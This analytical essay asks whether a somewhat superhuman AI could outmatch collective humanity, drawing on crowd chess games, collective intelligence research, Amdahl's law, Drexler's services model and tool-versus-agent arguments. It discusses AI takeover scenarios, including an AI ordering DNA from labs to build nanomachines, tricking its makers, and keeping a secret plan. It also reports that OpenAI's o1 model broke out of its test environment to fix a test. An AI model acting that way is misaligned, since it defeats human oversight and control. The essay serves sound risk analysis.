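Chess offers a rare chance to compare one exceptional person with a very large group. Choosing a move is close to a best-member task, because the team plays only one move and only one member has to find it. Before playing a team of internet users in 2025, Magnus Carlsen, the world's top-ranked player, joked that however many people joined, ["the average IQ will always be 100"], according to Firstpost's *Carlsen to participate in Magnus vs The World chess showdown* (2025). That average was not a good reason for confidence, because the team's strength was not the average of its members'.

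The best-documented game of this kind began in June 1999, when Garry Kasparov, then widely regarded as the strongest player in history, played White against anyone who wanted to vote. Microsoft (1999), which hosted the game, counted more than 58,000 voters from over 75 countries. Voters had 24 hours to choose each move, and the move with the most votes was played. Four players aged 14 to 19 coached them by recommending moves. Kasparov won after four months, when 51% of the voters chose to resign at move 62.

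Far fewer than 58,000 people analyzed the game seriously. *The Kasparov-World Match* (Marko and Haworth, 1999) reports about 5,000 votes a move and says that 90 to 95% of voters saw only the coaches' recommendations. A core of 10 to 20 regular analysts emerged on the game's bulletin board. This is partly an insider's account, since Peter Marko edited the team's guide to its best analysis.

The team's most important member was one of the coaches, 15-year-old Irina Krush. In *Kasparov versus the World*, Nielsen describes how she collected the best ideas from the bulletin board and from strong players elsewhere, and organised them in a public "analysis tree" of possible moves and replies. This saved people from repeating each other's work, and it gave voters a reason to trust her. From move 10 to move 50, the team always played the move she recommended. Nielsen argues that the team became stronger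 than any of its members.

Some of his readers disagree. One, a tournament player, thinks the game was Krush and a few grandmasters against Kasparov, with the crowd following their advice. He also explains that thousands of weak voters did little damage because their votes were scattered. A typical position has roughly 30 possible moves. If half the voters choose at random, they give each move less than 2% of the total vote. If the other half divide evenly between two moves that experts recommend, each of those gets at least 25%. A vote can therefore pick out expert advice even when most voters are not experts, as long as the bad votes don't concentrate on one move.

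The format helped the team in other ways. Players had a day or more for each move, so Kasparov's ability to calculate quickly at the board mattered less. The same reader would have bet that three ordinary grandmasters analysing together would beat Kasparov under these conditions. Both sides used computers, and members of the team ran chess programs and consulted databases of solved endgames. But Kasparov could read much of the team's discussion, and Nielsen says that he used it extensively.

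The end of the game is an example of a group failing to recognise its best member. Marko and Haworth report that the team's 54th move, a pawn advance, lost the game in theory, while later analysis suggested that a queen move would have drawn. Étienne Bacrot, one of the coaches, had recommended the queen move, but the voters followed Krush, who was wrong this time. Four moves later, a failed email delayed Krush's recommendation, and the team chose a move that members of the bulletin board already knew would lose quickly. There was also cheating. One member showed that he could supply 5% of the vote for a move by himself, and Microsoft overturned a later vote because of ballot stuffing.

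Carlsen's game, on Chess.com in April and May 2025, attracted a much larger crowd and ended in a draw. The team again had 24 hours to vote and played the most popular move. In its preview, *Announcing* (2025), Chess.com predicted that Carlsen would "almost definitely" win, and by a wide margin. TarjeiJS, in *Magnus Carlsen Held To Draw By 143,000 Players In Largest-Ever Online Chess Game*, reports that more than 143,000 people took part, advised by five coaches, and that Carlsen conceded the draw after 32 moves. Chess.com's rules ban chess engines, which are now far stronger than any human, but the ban is hard to enforce on so many people playing at home.

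The team cast 508,000 votes, or about 16,000 a move, so the average participant voted on only three or four moves. It nearly lost on move 5, when 35% of voters chose a natural-looking move that would have given away a piece. The move fell only 700 votes short of being played. Voting offers little protection when thousands of people make the same mistake. The players became more organised after this, and one coach, Dane Mattson, says they began to look in advance for moves that might lose the game.

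Similar games suggest that the 2025 draw was a good result for the crowd. Anatoly Karpov easily beat an internet team in 1996. Paul (2025), in *143,000 people teamed up to tie the world's top chess player*, adds that Viswanathan Anand beat about 70,000 people in 2024, and that Carlsen beat a team from Norway in 2014 but drew with one in 2002, when he was 11. In these six games, the individual won four times and drew twice. The 143,000 people played only about as well as Carlsen, and they needed expert advice and plenty of time to do it, whereas they would have beaten him easily if chess ability added up.

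### Whether groups have a general intelligence

People who do well on one kind of mental test tend to do well on others, and psychologists explain this with a general factor of intelligence. If groups had a similar factor, it might make sense to speak of a group's ability without naming a task.

Anita Woolley, Christopher Chabris and colleagues reported a general factor in group ability in *Evidence for a Collective Intelligence Factor in the Performance of Human Groups* (2010). They gave 699 people, working in groups of two to five, tasks including puzzles, brainstorming and negotiation. Groups that did well on one task tended to do well on others, and in the first of their two studies a single factor accounted for 43% of the variation in scores. This factor also predicted how well a group would later do on a more complicated task, such as playing draughts against a computer. It was only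 weakly related to the members' average intelligence or to that of the most intelligent member. Groups did better when their members were good at reading other people's emotions and when members shared the conversation more evenly.

Later studies challenged both parts of this finding. Timothy Bates and Shivani Gupta, in *Smart groups of smart people* (2017), tested 312 people in three studies and found that the members' IQs explained about 80% of the differences between groups. The same year, Marcus Credé and Garett Howardson reanalysed data from several earlier samples and found little support for a general factor. They pointed out that such a factor could appear simply because some groups tried less hard than others on every task.

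Christoph Riedl, Woolley and colleagues replied with *Quantifying collective intelligence in human groups* (2021), a much larger analysis of 1,356 groups from 22 studies. They again found a general factor, and how a group worked together predicted that factor better than its members' individual skill did. Woolley worked on both papers, so this was not an independent confirmation, but the sample is large enough that the original result is unlikely to have been chance. Researchers still dispute how much a group's ability depends on its members' own intelligence.

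Even if the factor is real, it compares small groups with each other, so it can help predict which of two teams will do better but cannot measure humanity's ability with a single number. It does not show how ability changes between a team of four and a civilization of billions, and even a high-scoring team would work differently when pulling a rope than when solving a riddle.

### Where collective humanity is the harder opponent

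The civilization baseline is therefore far above the human baseline for some tasks and barely above the best individual for others. It is highest for additive work that people can easily divide, such as growing food, building factories or testing thousands of possible drugs. Even if λ were 0.5, a severe parallelisation penalty, 8 billion people would still produce as much as about 89,000 people working without any penalty, and λ is probably much higher for routine labour. A machine only somewhat better than the best person would make no visible difference to the total.

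Having many people helps much less when success depends on a single idea. This matters for Grace's fast scenario, in which highly destructive ideas might be only slightly beyond human reach. If such an idea exists, and nobody can reach it in stages, a somewhat superhuman AI could find it before the rest of the world. Her objection does little to rule this out.

Judgements that people can average are in between. A large crowd is usually more accurate than most of its members, but shared mistakes limit how accurate it can be. A better-informed machine could exceed that limit without being anywhere near as productive as a civilization.

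On weakest-member tasks, a large society may be easier to defeat than one careful person. Suppose an attacker can enter a company's network if any employee opens a malicious attachment, and each employee has a 1% chance of doing so. The attacker has a 63% chance of getting in if the company has 100 employees, and is almost certain to get in if it has 1,000. If people notice the weakness and pay to fix it, they can change the task so that the company's safety no longer depends on its least careful employee. For example, the company can require two people to approve every important action, or divide its network so that one mistake exposes only a small part of it.

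Most ways of gaining power combine several kinds of task. The physicist Leo Szilard thought of the nuclear chain reaction in 1933, mostly by himself, but the Manhattan Project then needed a hundred thousand workers to turn the idea into a weapon. An AI system that could match Szilard would still need a workforce like that, or machines that could do the same jobs.

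## Whether one mind could match a large research effort

Grace uses the Manhattan Project to argue that a mind somewhat smarter than a person could not replace a hundred thousand workers. She points out that even von Neumann did not reduce the project to an afternoon's work. She allows that such a mind could greatly reduce the effort one project requires, especially if few people work in the field or if a few of the most capable people do most of the important work. But she doubts that it could make human researchers obsolete in many fields at once.

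This is hard to dispute for the machine Grace describes. Most replies instead concern a machine that thinks hundreds of times faster than a person or understands things no person can.

### What speed can replace

A mind that ran 300 times as fast as a human one would do a year of human thinking in about 29 hours. It would also avoid the parallelisation penalty, since it wouldn't have to hold meetings or explain half-finished ideas to colleagues. How much this helps depends on how severe the penalty is for people. Suppose that 100,000 people spent three years on the Manhattan Project and did nothing but think. If their efforts simply added up, the fast mind would need 1,000 years to do the same work. If λ were 0.5, the 100,000 people would accomplish only as much as about 316 people working without a penalty, and the fast mind would need a little over three years.

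Yudkowsky (2013), in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, gives a reason to think the penalty in research is severe, which is that many discoveries have to happen in order. Nobody could have invented the jet plane at the same time as the internal combustion engine, or the transistor before the discovery of electricity. He notes that the chip maker Intel had not doubled its research staff to produce new chips twice as fast, although it could probably have afforded to. Presumably Intel expected its best future ideas to depend on ideas it did not have yet.

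Computers can carry out long sequences of steps very quickly. If people had talked without a break for 150,000 years, making one remark every five seconds, they would have made about 10<sup>12</sup> remarks. An ordinary processor from 2013 could do about 10<sup>14</sup> operations one after another in a day. This suggests that a machine could think much faster than people do, though it does not show how fast, because each operation is far simpler than a remark.

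Yudkowsky also has the impression that science changed the world no more between 1970 and 2010 than between 1930 and 1970, even though the number of scientists grew hugely. He admits that he has only a distant grasp of most fields, and "real progress" has no agreed unit. Even if he is right, the implications for AI depend on the cause. If progress is slow because each discovery has to wait for the one before, a faster mind would help, but one with more hardware would not help much. If problems are simply getting harder, a machine would face the same difficulty. Yudkowsky mostly blames human institutions. He speculates, for example, that an organisation has room for only one to five "heroes", and that other talented people hold back when those places are taken. A single mind spread over more computers would not have this problem.

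Yudkowsky estimates that humanity as a whole carries out something like 10<sup>26</sup> operations a second, based on seven billion people with 100 billion neurons each, 1,000 connections per neuron and about 100 signals a second. He thinks a machine could compete with much less computation, because most people are not scientists or engineers, and those who are spend years learning what others already know. Researchers also sleep, and one who works 48 hours a week is working two-sevenths of the time, so a mind that never stopped would have 3.5 times as much working time.

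One objection is that an AI system would also have to spend most of its time earning a living. Yudkowsky replies that a machine could do routine paid work with a small part of its computing power, whereas a person's whole brain is tied up in any job. This is reasonable, but his argument is stronger when AI is compared with humanity in general than with the Manhattan Project, which had already assigned many of the right people to one problem.

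The first very capable system might also think more slowly than a person, even if it were already using a large share of the world's available computing power. Yudkowsky can't rule this out, but he doesn't expect faster hardware to matter much, because he thinks most of the gains will come from better algorithms.

### Waiting for the physical world

By early May 1945, the bomb that the United States later dropped on Hiroshima was ready except for its uranium. Workers didn't finish the last uranium part until late July, so faster thinking by the designers would not have made the bomb ready any sooner.

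Suppose that a fraction *f* of a project's duration is physical delay, and that a mind does everything else *s* times faster than people would. The whole project then goes faster by a factor of

$$\frac{1}{f + (1-f)/s}$$

This can never exceed 1/*f*, however large *s* becomes. Computer scientists call the same formula Amdahl's law and use it to calculate how much faster a whole program runs when only part of it speeds up.

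| Share of time spent waiting (*f*) | Speed-up if thought is 10 times faster | 100 times faster | 1,000 times faster | Upper limit (1/*f*) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2 |
| 0.2 | 3.6 | 4.8 | 5.0 | 5 |
| 0.01 | 9.2 | 50 | 91 | 100 |
| 0.001 | 9.9 | 91 | 500 | 1,000 |

If waiting takes up a fifth of a project, a mind ten times faster than a person gets most of the possible gain. For a mind without a body, *f*, the share of the project that faster thinking can't shorten, also includes every job that it leaves to people working at ordinary speed. Most of the Manhattan Project's workers built or ran plants, so *f* would have been large.

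The value of *f* is close to zero in pure mathematics, which Yudkowsky gives as the extreme case of a field that depends only on how fast people think. It is also small for much of programming, for code-breaking and for finding security flaws in software, because a computer can test an idea in seconds. It is small in engineering too when a simulation is accurate enough to replace a prototype. At the other extreme, particle physicists wait for accelerators and astronomers wait for telescopes. Yudkowsky thinks that doubling the speed of every astronomer might do little for astronomy, because they would still have to wait for telescope time. Grace similarly expects science to become extremely fast only where thinking was the main bottleneck, which she says is not the case in medicine.

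AI research is somewhere in between, because researchers have to train systems to find out whether an idea works. In his reply to Chollet, Yudkowsky guessed that AI researchers who thought 1,000 times faster might make progress 50 times faster. If waiting were the only thing slowing them, *f* would be about 2%. If *f* were 20%, they would progress only five times faster, so his guess depends heavily on how long the experiments take.

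Yudkowsky argues that *f* is small in most fields, since most laboratories close at night. If equipment were the bottleneck, he says, they would run it around the clock, as particle physicists and astronomers do. But some experiments continue after everybody has gone home, such as cells growing in an incubator. Closing at night therefore doesn't show that waiting takes up little of a laboratory's time, although the work would probably go faster if the staff never slept.

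A better argument is that *f* can change. People have had little reason to build faster instruments or robotic hands while slow human brains set the pace. If thinking became cheap, money would move to removing the remaining delays. Yudkowsky accepts that building new equipment would itself be slow compared with rewriting an algorithm. Trying several methods at once can also reduce waiting. The Manhattan Project built plants for several methods of making bomb material before anyone knew which would work best. But this took a great deal of money and labour, which a single mind might not have.

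### Whether a better mind needs fewer experiments

A mind could also save time by learning more from each experiment. Before the first nuclear reactor ran in Chicago in December 1942, the physicist Enrico Fermi had calculated that it would be able to sustain a chain reaction somewhere between the 56th and 57th layers of uranium. During the test he correctly predicted when the reaction would become self-sustaining. Its rate then doubled every two minutes until his team shut it down 28 minutes later. Yudkowsky explains that a slightly more reactive pile could have doubled its rate every tenth of a second. People who kept adding uranium to see what happened could have caused a disaster, and having more of them would not have helped. But Fermi's calculation relied on measurements from a long series of smaller piles, so his understanding reduced the number of experiments he needed but did not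 replace them.

Yudkowsky doubts that more time or more people can always make up for a lack of understanding. Some people never grasp linear algebra. An immortal person with enough paper could in principle simulate von Neumann's brain by following written rules, but would still not understand the answers von Neumann gave. Humanity may likewise be unable to understand some ideas. Yudkowsky concedes that human-level thinking seems sufficient to grasp every future technology people can now imagine. This is weak evidence, since people would have trouble imagining a technology they could not grasp.

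The most extreme claim about learning from little evidence comes from Yudkowsky's short story *That Alien Message* (2008). In its world, the average IQ is 140 and scientists as able as Einstein are common. The stars begin to flicker, sending one bit of data a second. The message stops after six weeks and turns out to be a single picture. The next picture arrives ten years later. By the third picture, physicists have worked out much of the physics of the universe it came from.

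The senders are slow, fairly stupid beings who run our universe as a simulation. The humans pretend to be stupid too, get access to the senders' internet, and solve their equivalent of predicting how proteins fold. They then trick someone into mixing a few vials, which produces tiny machines that build better machines. This takes three days for the senders and half a billion years for the humans. The humans represent an AI system and the senders its makers.

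Yudkowsky argues that even Einstein used his evidence very inefficiently. He says a superintelligence watching a falling apple through a webcam would be considering general relativity as a hypothesis by the third frame. He means something close to an ideal reasoner, far beyond Grace's superhuman AI. A later summary, *[SEQ RERUN] That Alien Message*, makes the more modest claim that a huge team could work out something like Galileo's law of falling bodies from one or two frames.

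Thinking of a hypothesis is very different from having reason to believe it. For an apple falling near the ground, the predictions of general relativity and Newton's theory differ by about one part in a billion, which no webcam could detect. One reader of *That Alien Message* objected that even a single bit is enough to generate endless hypotheses, but leaves nearly all of them about equally likely. Another complained that the pictures would mostly repeat the same information. The story partly reflects this, since the later pictures add little. Its characters also learn a great deal from physics papers by the senders, who had done the experiments.

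Other readers thought the difference in speed was unrealistic. Half a billion years in three days means thinking roughly 60 billion times faster. But it matters more to Grace's objection that the fast side is a whole civilization. She had said that greater intelligence would not bring society-level achievements unless the entity was the size of a society, as it is here. In the story, a fast, clever civilization beats a slow, dull one, so it is weak evidence about what one clever mind could do. Yudkowsky later described a fast AI similarly, as a high-speed civilization in a box with slow internet access.

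The history of general relativity supports a weaker version of his point. Astronomers had known since 1859 that Mercury's orbit did not quite fit Newton's theory, but nobody explained it correctly until Einstein in 1915. A better physicist might have explained it from the same observations decades earlier. Data already collected may allow similar discoveries, and a mind that made them would not have to wait for new experiments.

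### The ribosome reply

Nate Soares, who then led the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, answered Grace in a short tweet, arguing among other things that ribosomes show that some enormous powers depend only on thought. A ribosome is a molecular machine inside a cell that reads genetic instructions and assembles proteins. Soares did not spell out the argument, but he presumably meant that ribosomes prove physics allows tiny, programmable factories. Every laboratory that grows cells already has billions of them, so on this argument somebody who knew exactly which instructions to write could make extraordinary things without a hundred thousand workers.

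In Yudkowsky's scenario for rapid technological development, an AI system emails DNA sequences to commercial laboratories, some of which promise results in 72 hours. It uses the resulting proteins to build better molecular factories, which then build faster computers and other equipment. If this is possible, the physical delay in making a powerful technology could be days rather than years. A sufficiently fast mind would still find the wait very long, and Yudkowsky jokes that four days might feel to it like 20,000 years.

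This is the best reply to the Manhattan Project example, because it suggests that some weapons might not need a project that large. But ribosomes evolved over billions of years through trial and error in real organisms, so they are not evidence that thinking alone can produce such machines.

Yudkowsky suggested that molecular nanotechnology might follow very soon if protein structure prediction turned out to be a purely intellectual problem. In 2020 DeepMind's AI system AlphaFold 2 largely solved that problem for single proteins. Its success depended on decades of laboratory work, which had produced the about 170,000 structures it learned from. Nobody has yet built the kind of nanotechnology Yudkowsky described, which counts somewhat against "very soon". However, AlphaFold only predicts shapes, and he had in mind a machine that could also decide what to build.

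Even perfect understanding would help only where there is room to do better. Grace points out that no machine can beat a good player at noughts and crosses, and that forks are already about as good as they can be. She also doubts that AI could forecast the weather much further ahead than people can. There may be much more room where people use clumsy methods. Calculators, for instance, were predictably better than people at arithmetic, because people can keep only a few digits in their heads.

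### Planning in an unpredictable world

Taking power requires strategy as well as inventions. In *AI will change the world, but won't take it over* (2022), the computer scientists Boaz Barak and Ben Edelman argued that extra intelligence helps less with long-range strategy than with short tasks whose results people can easily measure. They compare this to weather forecasting. A sophisticated forecast is much better than a simple rule over a few days, but small uncertainties grow until it is no better than the seasonal average. Barak and Edelman expect the same limit to apply to plans for companies and countries, so AI would have a large advantage over humans as an engineer but not as a chief executive.

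Barak and Edelman's evidence comes from tests that Swedish men took on entering the army. Men who became doctors had scored about 1.2 standard deviations above average, those who became heads of companies with at least 250 employees about 0.85, and those who became mayors about 0.6. Yet the company heads earned three times as much as the doctors. If the ability to process information were the key to leadership, they say, leaders should come from the top 0.1% of scores, about three standard deviations above average.

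This comparison is weaker than it looks because the test's scale runs from 1 to 9, and 9 is only about two standard deviations above average, so no profession could have averaged three standard deviations above. The comparison with doctors is more useful, but it covers only the human range, so it can't show what would happen if a leader were far outside it.

Barak and Edelman also think that long-range strategy is hard to learn. If each step of a plan has a 1% chance of leading to a dead end, a system gets through 100 steps about 37% of the time, but through 1,000 steps only about once in 23,000 attempts. A chess program can play millions of games and return to any position to try something else, while a company can't replay a past year to test a different strategy. Developers have since trained systems on much longer tasks than they did in 2022, but a strategy that takes ten years to judge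 still provides very little to learn from.

They add that people might not follow such a strategy even if it were good. A chess program may sacrifice its queen for reasons that nobody can explain except by listing an enormous number of possible continuations. A board of directors would have to accept a business plan that was just as hard to explain on trust. This is a good reason to doubt that companies will hand over control willingly, but it doesn't apply to a system that keeps its plan secret.

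One reader replied to Barak and Edelman that an AI system needs only one strategy that gives it a decisive advantage, so the two would have to show that no such strategy exists. The reader is right that Barak and Edelman's argument is about what usually happens. Another reader objected that scientists also work on long-range plans. The mathematician Richard Hamilton had an outline for proving the Poincaré conjecture, a problem about three-dimensional shapes, long before Grigori Perelman completed the proof. Many chief executives, by contrast, mainly worry about the next quarter. The example suggests that the obstacle to long-range planning is noise rather than length. Nobody is trying to change the theorem, so a mathematical programme can stay predictable for decades.

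A strategist may not need to see far ahead. If two investors start with the same amount and one's investments grow 1% a month faster, that investor will have 3.3 times as much as the other after ten years, without ever making a ten-year forecast. Speed also reduces the need to predict, because a fast mind can wait to see what happens and still respond first. Yudkowsky asks at what point an AI system would act faster than governments, which take weeks or months to react. Barak and Edelman give good reasons to doubt that an AI system could follow an elaborate secret plan for decades, but less reason to doubt that it could win by making many ordinary decisions better and sooner.

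### When one mind would be enough

Speed and waiting time affect the outcome in different ways. Suppose that *N* researchers finish a project in a certain time, and a fraction *f* of that time is waiting. A single mind would have to wait just as long, so to finish at the same time it only has to match the researchers' thinking. It can do this if it is *N*<sup>λ</sup> times as fast as one of them. To finish *k* times sooner, it needs *f* to be less than 1/*k*, and its speed must be at least

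$$s = \frac{(1-f)N^{\lambda}}{1/k - f}$$

For example, a mind 32 times as fast as one researcher would match 1,000 researchers who have a severe parallelisation penalty (λ = 0.5) and spend a fifth of their time waiting. It would need to be 84 times as fast to finish in half the time, and about 500 times as fast to finish in a quarter of the time. No speed would let it finish in a fifth of the time. This assumes that the mind knows every specialism the team did, and that it has the same equipment and somebody to operate it.

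A somewhat superhuman mind would therefore fall far short in most projects of this size. It could still do better than the team if success depended on one idea that nobody could reach in stages, or if only a few people were working on the problem. A mind hundreds of times faster than a person could match a large team in mathematics or software, because it would need little help in those fields.

To produce a weapon, the AI would also need laboratories, materials and people or machines to do the physical work, and it would have to keep them until the work was finished. If that took years and required large factories, other people would have time to notice and intervene. They might not have time if a few vials from a commercial laboratory were enough, but nobody knows whether that is possible.

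## People equipped with software against AI agents

If an AI system became very good at finding security flaws, a company's engineers could defend against it by using software to find flaws too, rather than searching by eye. Grace makes the general point in her second objection, calling human-level capability "a moving target" because people's tools improve along with AI.

Grace gives the example of an AI agent that makes art. It would have been much faster than an artist in 2015, but perhaps hardly faster than one in late 2022, who could use an image generator. If people get each new ability as a tool at about the time that agents acquire it, agents may never have an overwhelming lead at important tasks, though Grace allows that they might.

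A participant in the 2014 reading group on *Superintelligence* had made much the same point about Bostrom's graph. Bostrom drew the human and civilization baselines flat, but the participant thought both should slope upwards because people's software, information sources and means of communication keep improving. Another participant noted that crossover, after which a system does most of its own improvement, would then come at a higher level of ability. Better-equipped people would contribute more to the system's progress, so the system would have to be more capable to contribute more than they do.

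Grace argues that a smaller performance gap between AI systems and people with tools puts less pressure on the world to let AI systems gain power, though she does not claim that people with tools would outperform them. People would then lose control more slowly and could more easily prevent it, for example by subsidising human involvement. Trust would also matter more, because an employer can't be sure of an AI agent's goals. If the agent is only slightly better than a person with good software, the employer has a reason to choose the person.

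### What an agent gains over a person with a tool

Grace lists three advantages that an agent might have over a person using a tool, but isn't sure that two of them matter much. One of these two is that no equivalent tool may exist, because training a sufficiently capable system might always produce an agent. The other is that an agent can make every step serve the final goal. Software that designs one part of a machine may lack information about the machine's purpose, and so may make a choice that suits the part but not the whole.

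The agents' remaining advantage is convenience. Someone who can multiply quickly in their head does it more often than someone who has to get out a calculator. Grace guesses that this helps with buying groceries but not with large financial decisions, where finding the calculator takes a tiny part of the time. She therefore expects agents to do best at rapid interaction with people and in situations that change quickly. Tools might still do most of the work on large, one-off tasks such as advanced science.

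But large tasks often consist of many small ones. Suppose a research project involves putting 100,000 questions to a piece of software, and a person loses ten seconds on each. That adds up to about 278 hours, or seven working weeks. That delay hardly matters in a five-year project, but it matters a great deal if an agent could finish the whole project in a weekend. How much convenience matters therefore depends on how often a person has to step in, as well as on the size of the task.

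### Drexler's alternative to a single agent

In *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), the engineer Eric Drexler argues in detail that equivalent tools will exist. He thinks of advanced AI as a large collection of services, each doing a particular kind of task. A translation service, for example, might need superhuman knowledge of history, chemistry and psychology, but its job would still end once it had translated the text.

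Developers can gradually automate the tasks that make up AI research, such as designing and testing systems. Drexler expects this to lead to "comprehensive AI services", which would include the service of creating new services. Agents would then be one kind of product among many. He argues that anyone able to build a self-improving agent could already build such services, and more easily. People would therefore have, or at least could have, superhuman advice and security software before they faced a superhuman agent.

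Drexler applies this to cancer research. A paper on AI safety had described how a superintelligent system told to cure cancer might steal resources or kidnap people to experiment on. He replies that medical research is many jobs, including running experiments, comparing proposals and allocating money, and that the law already requires human oversight of much of it. Different systems could do these jobs without anyone giving a single agent the goal of curing cancer.

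The order of events matters because Bostrom's superpowers are relative to what the rest of civilization can do. Drexler points out that an ability could be enormous by present standards and still not be a superpower, because others might have it too. He suggests that a well-prepared society could use superhuman systems to simulate attacks and design defences against them, giving the defenders far greater resources. It could then deploy these defences before any hostile agent existed.

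Drexler calls this an outline, and it requires somebody to pay for the defences early. He also accepts that rapid progress based on one group's private software could open a wide gap between that group and everyone else, with most people left using older tools. Looking back four years later, one reader thought Drexler's account had neglected foundation models, which developers train once on a huge range of material and then adapt to many tasks. A service built on such a model may have abilities that its task doesn't need, so it is harder to infer what the system could do from the limits of its task.

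### The pressure to remove the person

The idea that people could have the benefits of advanced AI without building agents is older than Drexler's report. In 2011 Holden Karnofsky, who then ran the charity evaluator GiveWell, gave Google Maps as an example of what he called a tool. Google Maps scores possible routes and shows the best one, and the user decides whether to take it. The writer Gwern Branwen argues in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* that competition will make this arrangement unstable.

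Part of the argument is that people slow the software down. If a person's approval takes half the time of each financial trade, then by Amdahl's law even infinitely fast software can only double the rate of trading. The better the software becomes, the more a firm gains by removing the person, even if the agent that replaces them is worse in other ways. People who remain may also become less useful. Gwern compares them to drivers who follow satellite navigation without thinking, and says that the US Air Force has struggled to recruit enough pilots to oversee its drones, which puts its existing pilots under pressure to approve decisions automatically.

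Drexler agrees that speed favours AI control of missile defence and trading, but thinks strategy is different. The United States has revised its nuclear strategy over decades, even though the strategy calls for a very fast response. A system that can make excellent decisions can also suggest excellent options, and a leader in a hurry could choose one of them. Drexler therefore expects senior decision makers to keep their authority.

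Whether leaders could keep control of decisions without falling behind rivals depends on how long the rest of the process takes. If analysts work for 29 days on a decision and a leader then spends a day reviewing it, removing the leader saves only about 3% of the time. If software cuts the analysts' work to an hour, the same review takes up 96% of the total time. The leader might still refuse to give up control, but refusing would be a much greater disadvantage if rivals had already given it up.

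Gwern also argues that agents will be more intelligent than tools, because a system that can choose its own data or experiments learns more from the same resources. For example, a medical trial that can stop as soon as the evidence is clear often needs only a fraction of the patients that a trial of fixed size does. Agents are also at least as good as tools, because an agent can do whatever a tool can by choosing only to answer questions. This assumes that the agent has enough data to learn when acting doesn't help.

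The proof doesn't show how much better agents are, and Grace's objection depends on this. Gwern also uses "agent" very broadly. His examples include neural networks that choose which part of a picture to examine closely, which they can do without having any goal in the outside world. One reader replied that tools and agents will specialise. He argued that training a large model to predict existing data uses computing power so efficiently that such models will do most of the thinking, even when an agent directs them.

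Two shorter pieces add reasons to expect the boundary between tools and agents to break down. *Tools want to become agents* argues that a tool asked for the best plan should recommend using its owner's most effective resource, the tool itself. A person would still have to accept that recommendation, but *Aren't AIs just tools?*, on the website of Yudkowsky and Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, argues that AI companies are already trying to make their systems more agentic because customers want this. So the commercial part of Gwern's argument has held up well, whatever the size of agents' advantage. The same piece also says that OpenAI's o1 model once broke out of its test environment to fix a broken test, though nobody had designed it to.

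### Counting people and AI together

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor think the comparison between people and AI is misconceived. In *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in 2025, they argue that power, the ability to change one's environment, is what matters. Like Grace in her example of Alice and Bob, they attribute modern people's power to better knowledge and technology, and they see AI as more technology of this kind. They don't think AI is, in any useful sense, more intelligent than people using AI.

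They treat chess as an exception. A person working with a chess program can hardly do better than play whatever it suggests, and they attribute this to the program's speed. They expect few important tasks to be like this, partly because they think people are already close to the limit of what anyone could achieve in some fields, such as forecasting elections. When a task does need superhuman speed, as in controlling a nuclear reactor, people can build a narrow automatic system for the fast part and keep control of the rest.

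Narayanan and Kapoor propose controlling AI with methods from other kinds of engineering, such as audits, automatic shutdowns and giving each system access only to what it needs. They don't want a person to approve every action, because they accept that the reviewer would end up approving actions without checking them, or that competitors who took more risks would win. They predict that more and more human work will consist of supervising AI and specifying what it should do.

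A 2026 response, *AI is Not Normal Technology*, objects that their claim about intelligence is true almost by definition. If a person and an AI system are counted as one unit, any improvement in the system counts as an improvement in the person. It adds that AI systems can use tools too, and that speed does not explain all of their successes. People's methods for predicting the shapes of proteins had stalled at about 40% accuracy, and AlphaFold reached about 90%.

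A biologist with AlphaFold predicts protein shapes as well as AlphaFold does, so the example doesn't strictly refute Narayanan and Kapoor. But it shows that the biologist adds nothing to the prediction itself, only the decisions about which protein to study and what to do with the answer. Those decisions matter to the question of who is in control. An AI agent that made its own decisions would equal the biologist at prediction, so whether it could compete with the biologist would depend on the rest of the work.

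### How mixed teams perform

Chess has the longest record of people teaming up with software. After a computer beat him in 1997, Garry Kasparov promoted games in which each side was a person using a chess program, a pairing sometimes called a centaur. According to *AI is Not Normal Technology*, he argued from 1998 until at least 2017 that these teams could beat the strongest computer playing alone.

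He was right for some years, but Gwern describes how the person's role shrank. At first, grandmasters chose most of the moves and used a program to check for blunders. Later, the programs did most of the playing, and people who were not necessarily grandmasters helped by choosing between several programs' suggestions. By about 2007, teams were increasingly winning because the person on the other side made a mistake, which could be as trivial as clicking on the wrong square. By then, people mainly prepared opening moves before the game. Gwern gives 2007 as the critical date, while *AI is Not Normal Technology* says that people became useless in around 2013. Either way, a person remained a useful partner for at least ten years after a machine beat the world champion.

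A simple model shows why a useful partner can become a harmful one without getting any worse. Suppose that an AI system makes mistakes at a rate *e*. A person who reviews its answers corrects a fraction *c* of the mistakes but also spoils a fraction *w* of the right answers. The team's error rate is then

$$e(1-c) + (1-e)w$$

If the person corrects half of the mistakes and spoils 5% of the right answers, the results are as follows:

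| AI's error rate alone | Error rate with the person |
|---|---|
| 20% | 14% |
| 10% | 9.5% |
| 5% | 7.3% |
| 2% | 5.9% |

The same person reduces a poor system's errors by almost a third but nearly triples a very good system's errors. To keep helping, people have to learn to interfere less as the system improves. Someone who changed only 0.5% of the right answers to wrong ones would cut the best system's error rate from 2% to about 1.5%.

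Experiments on other tasks fit this pattern. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 106 experiments from January 2020 to June 2023 that compared people alone, AI alone and the two together. The tasks included classifying images and predicting house prices. On average, the combinations did 0.23 standard deviations worse than whichever of the two was better alone (95% confidence interval 0.07 to 0.39). If scores followed a bell curve, the average combination would be at about the 41st percentile of the better party's results.

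Combining people with AI improved performance when the people were better than the AI alone and reduced it when the AI was better. Combinations also did worse at making decisions and better at creating content. Decisions resemble the best-member tasks on which groups often fail to recognise who is right, and a person with an AI adviser can make the same mistake.

*The Human-AI Collaboration Paradox*, a summary by Design Meets AI, reports that people working with AI usually beat people working alone. This supports part of Grace's objection, since tools raised human performance and an agent would have had to beat that higher level. People working with AI also fell short of the better of the two alone, person or AI, by a fairly small margin. But most of the tasks were short and used systems that are now old, so the gap may be very different for a long project with a recent system.

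A newer review, *AutoAnalysis* (2026), finds a similar shortfall of 0.35 standard deviations, with an interval from 0.18 to 0.52. In this self-updating review, AI agents find the studies, extract the results and combine them with very little human help. The interval overlaps heavily with the earlier one, so it isn't good evidence that teams have become worse. *Fostering human learning is crucial for boosting human–AI synergy* (2025) argues that experiments should test how people learn to work with AI, for example through feedback. In the model above, learning would raise *c* or lower *w*. If few experiments gave people the chance to learn, the average may underestimate experienced teams.

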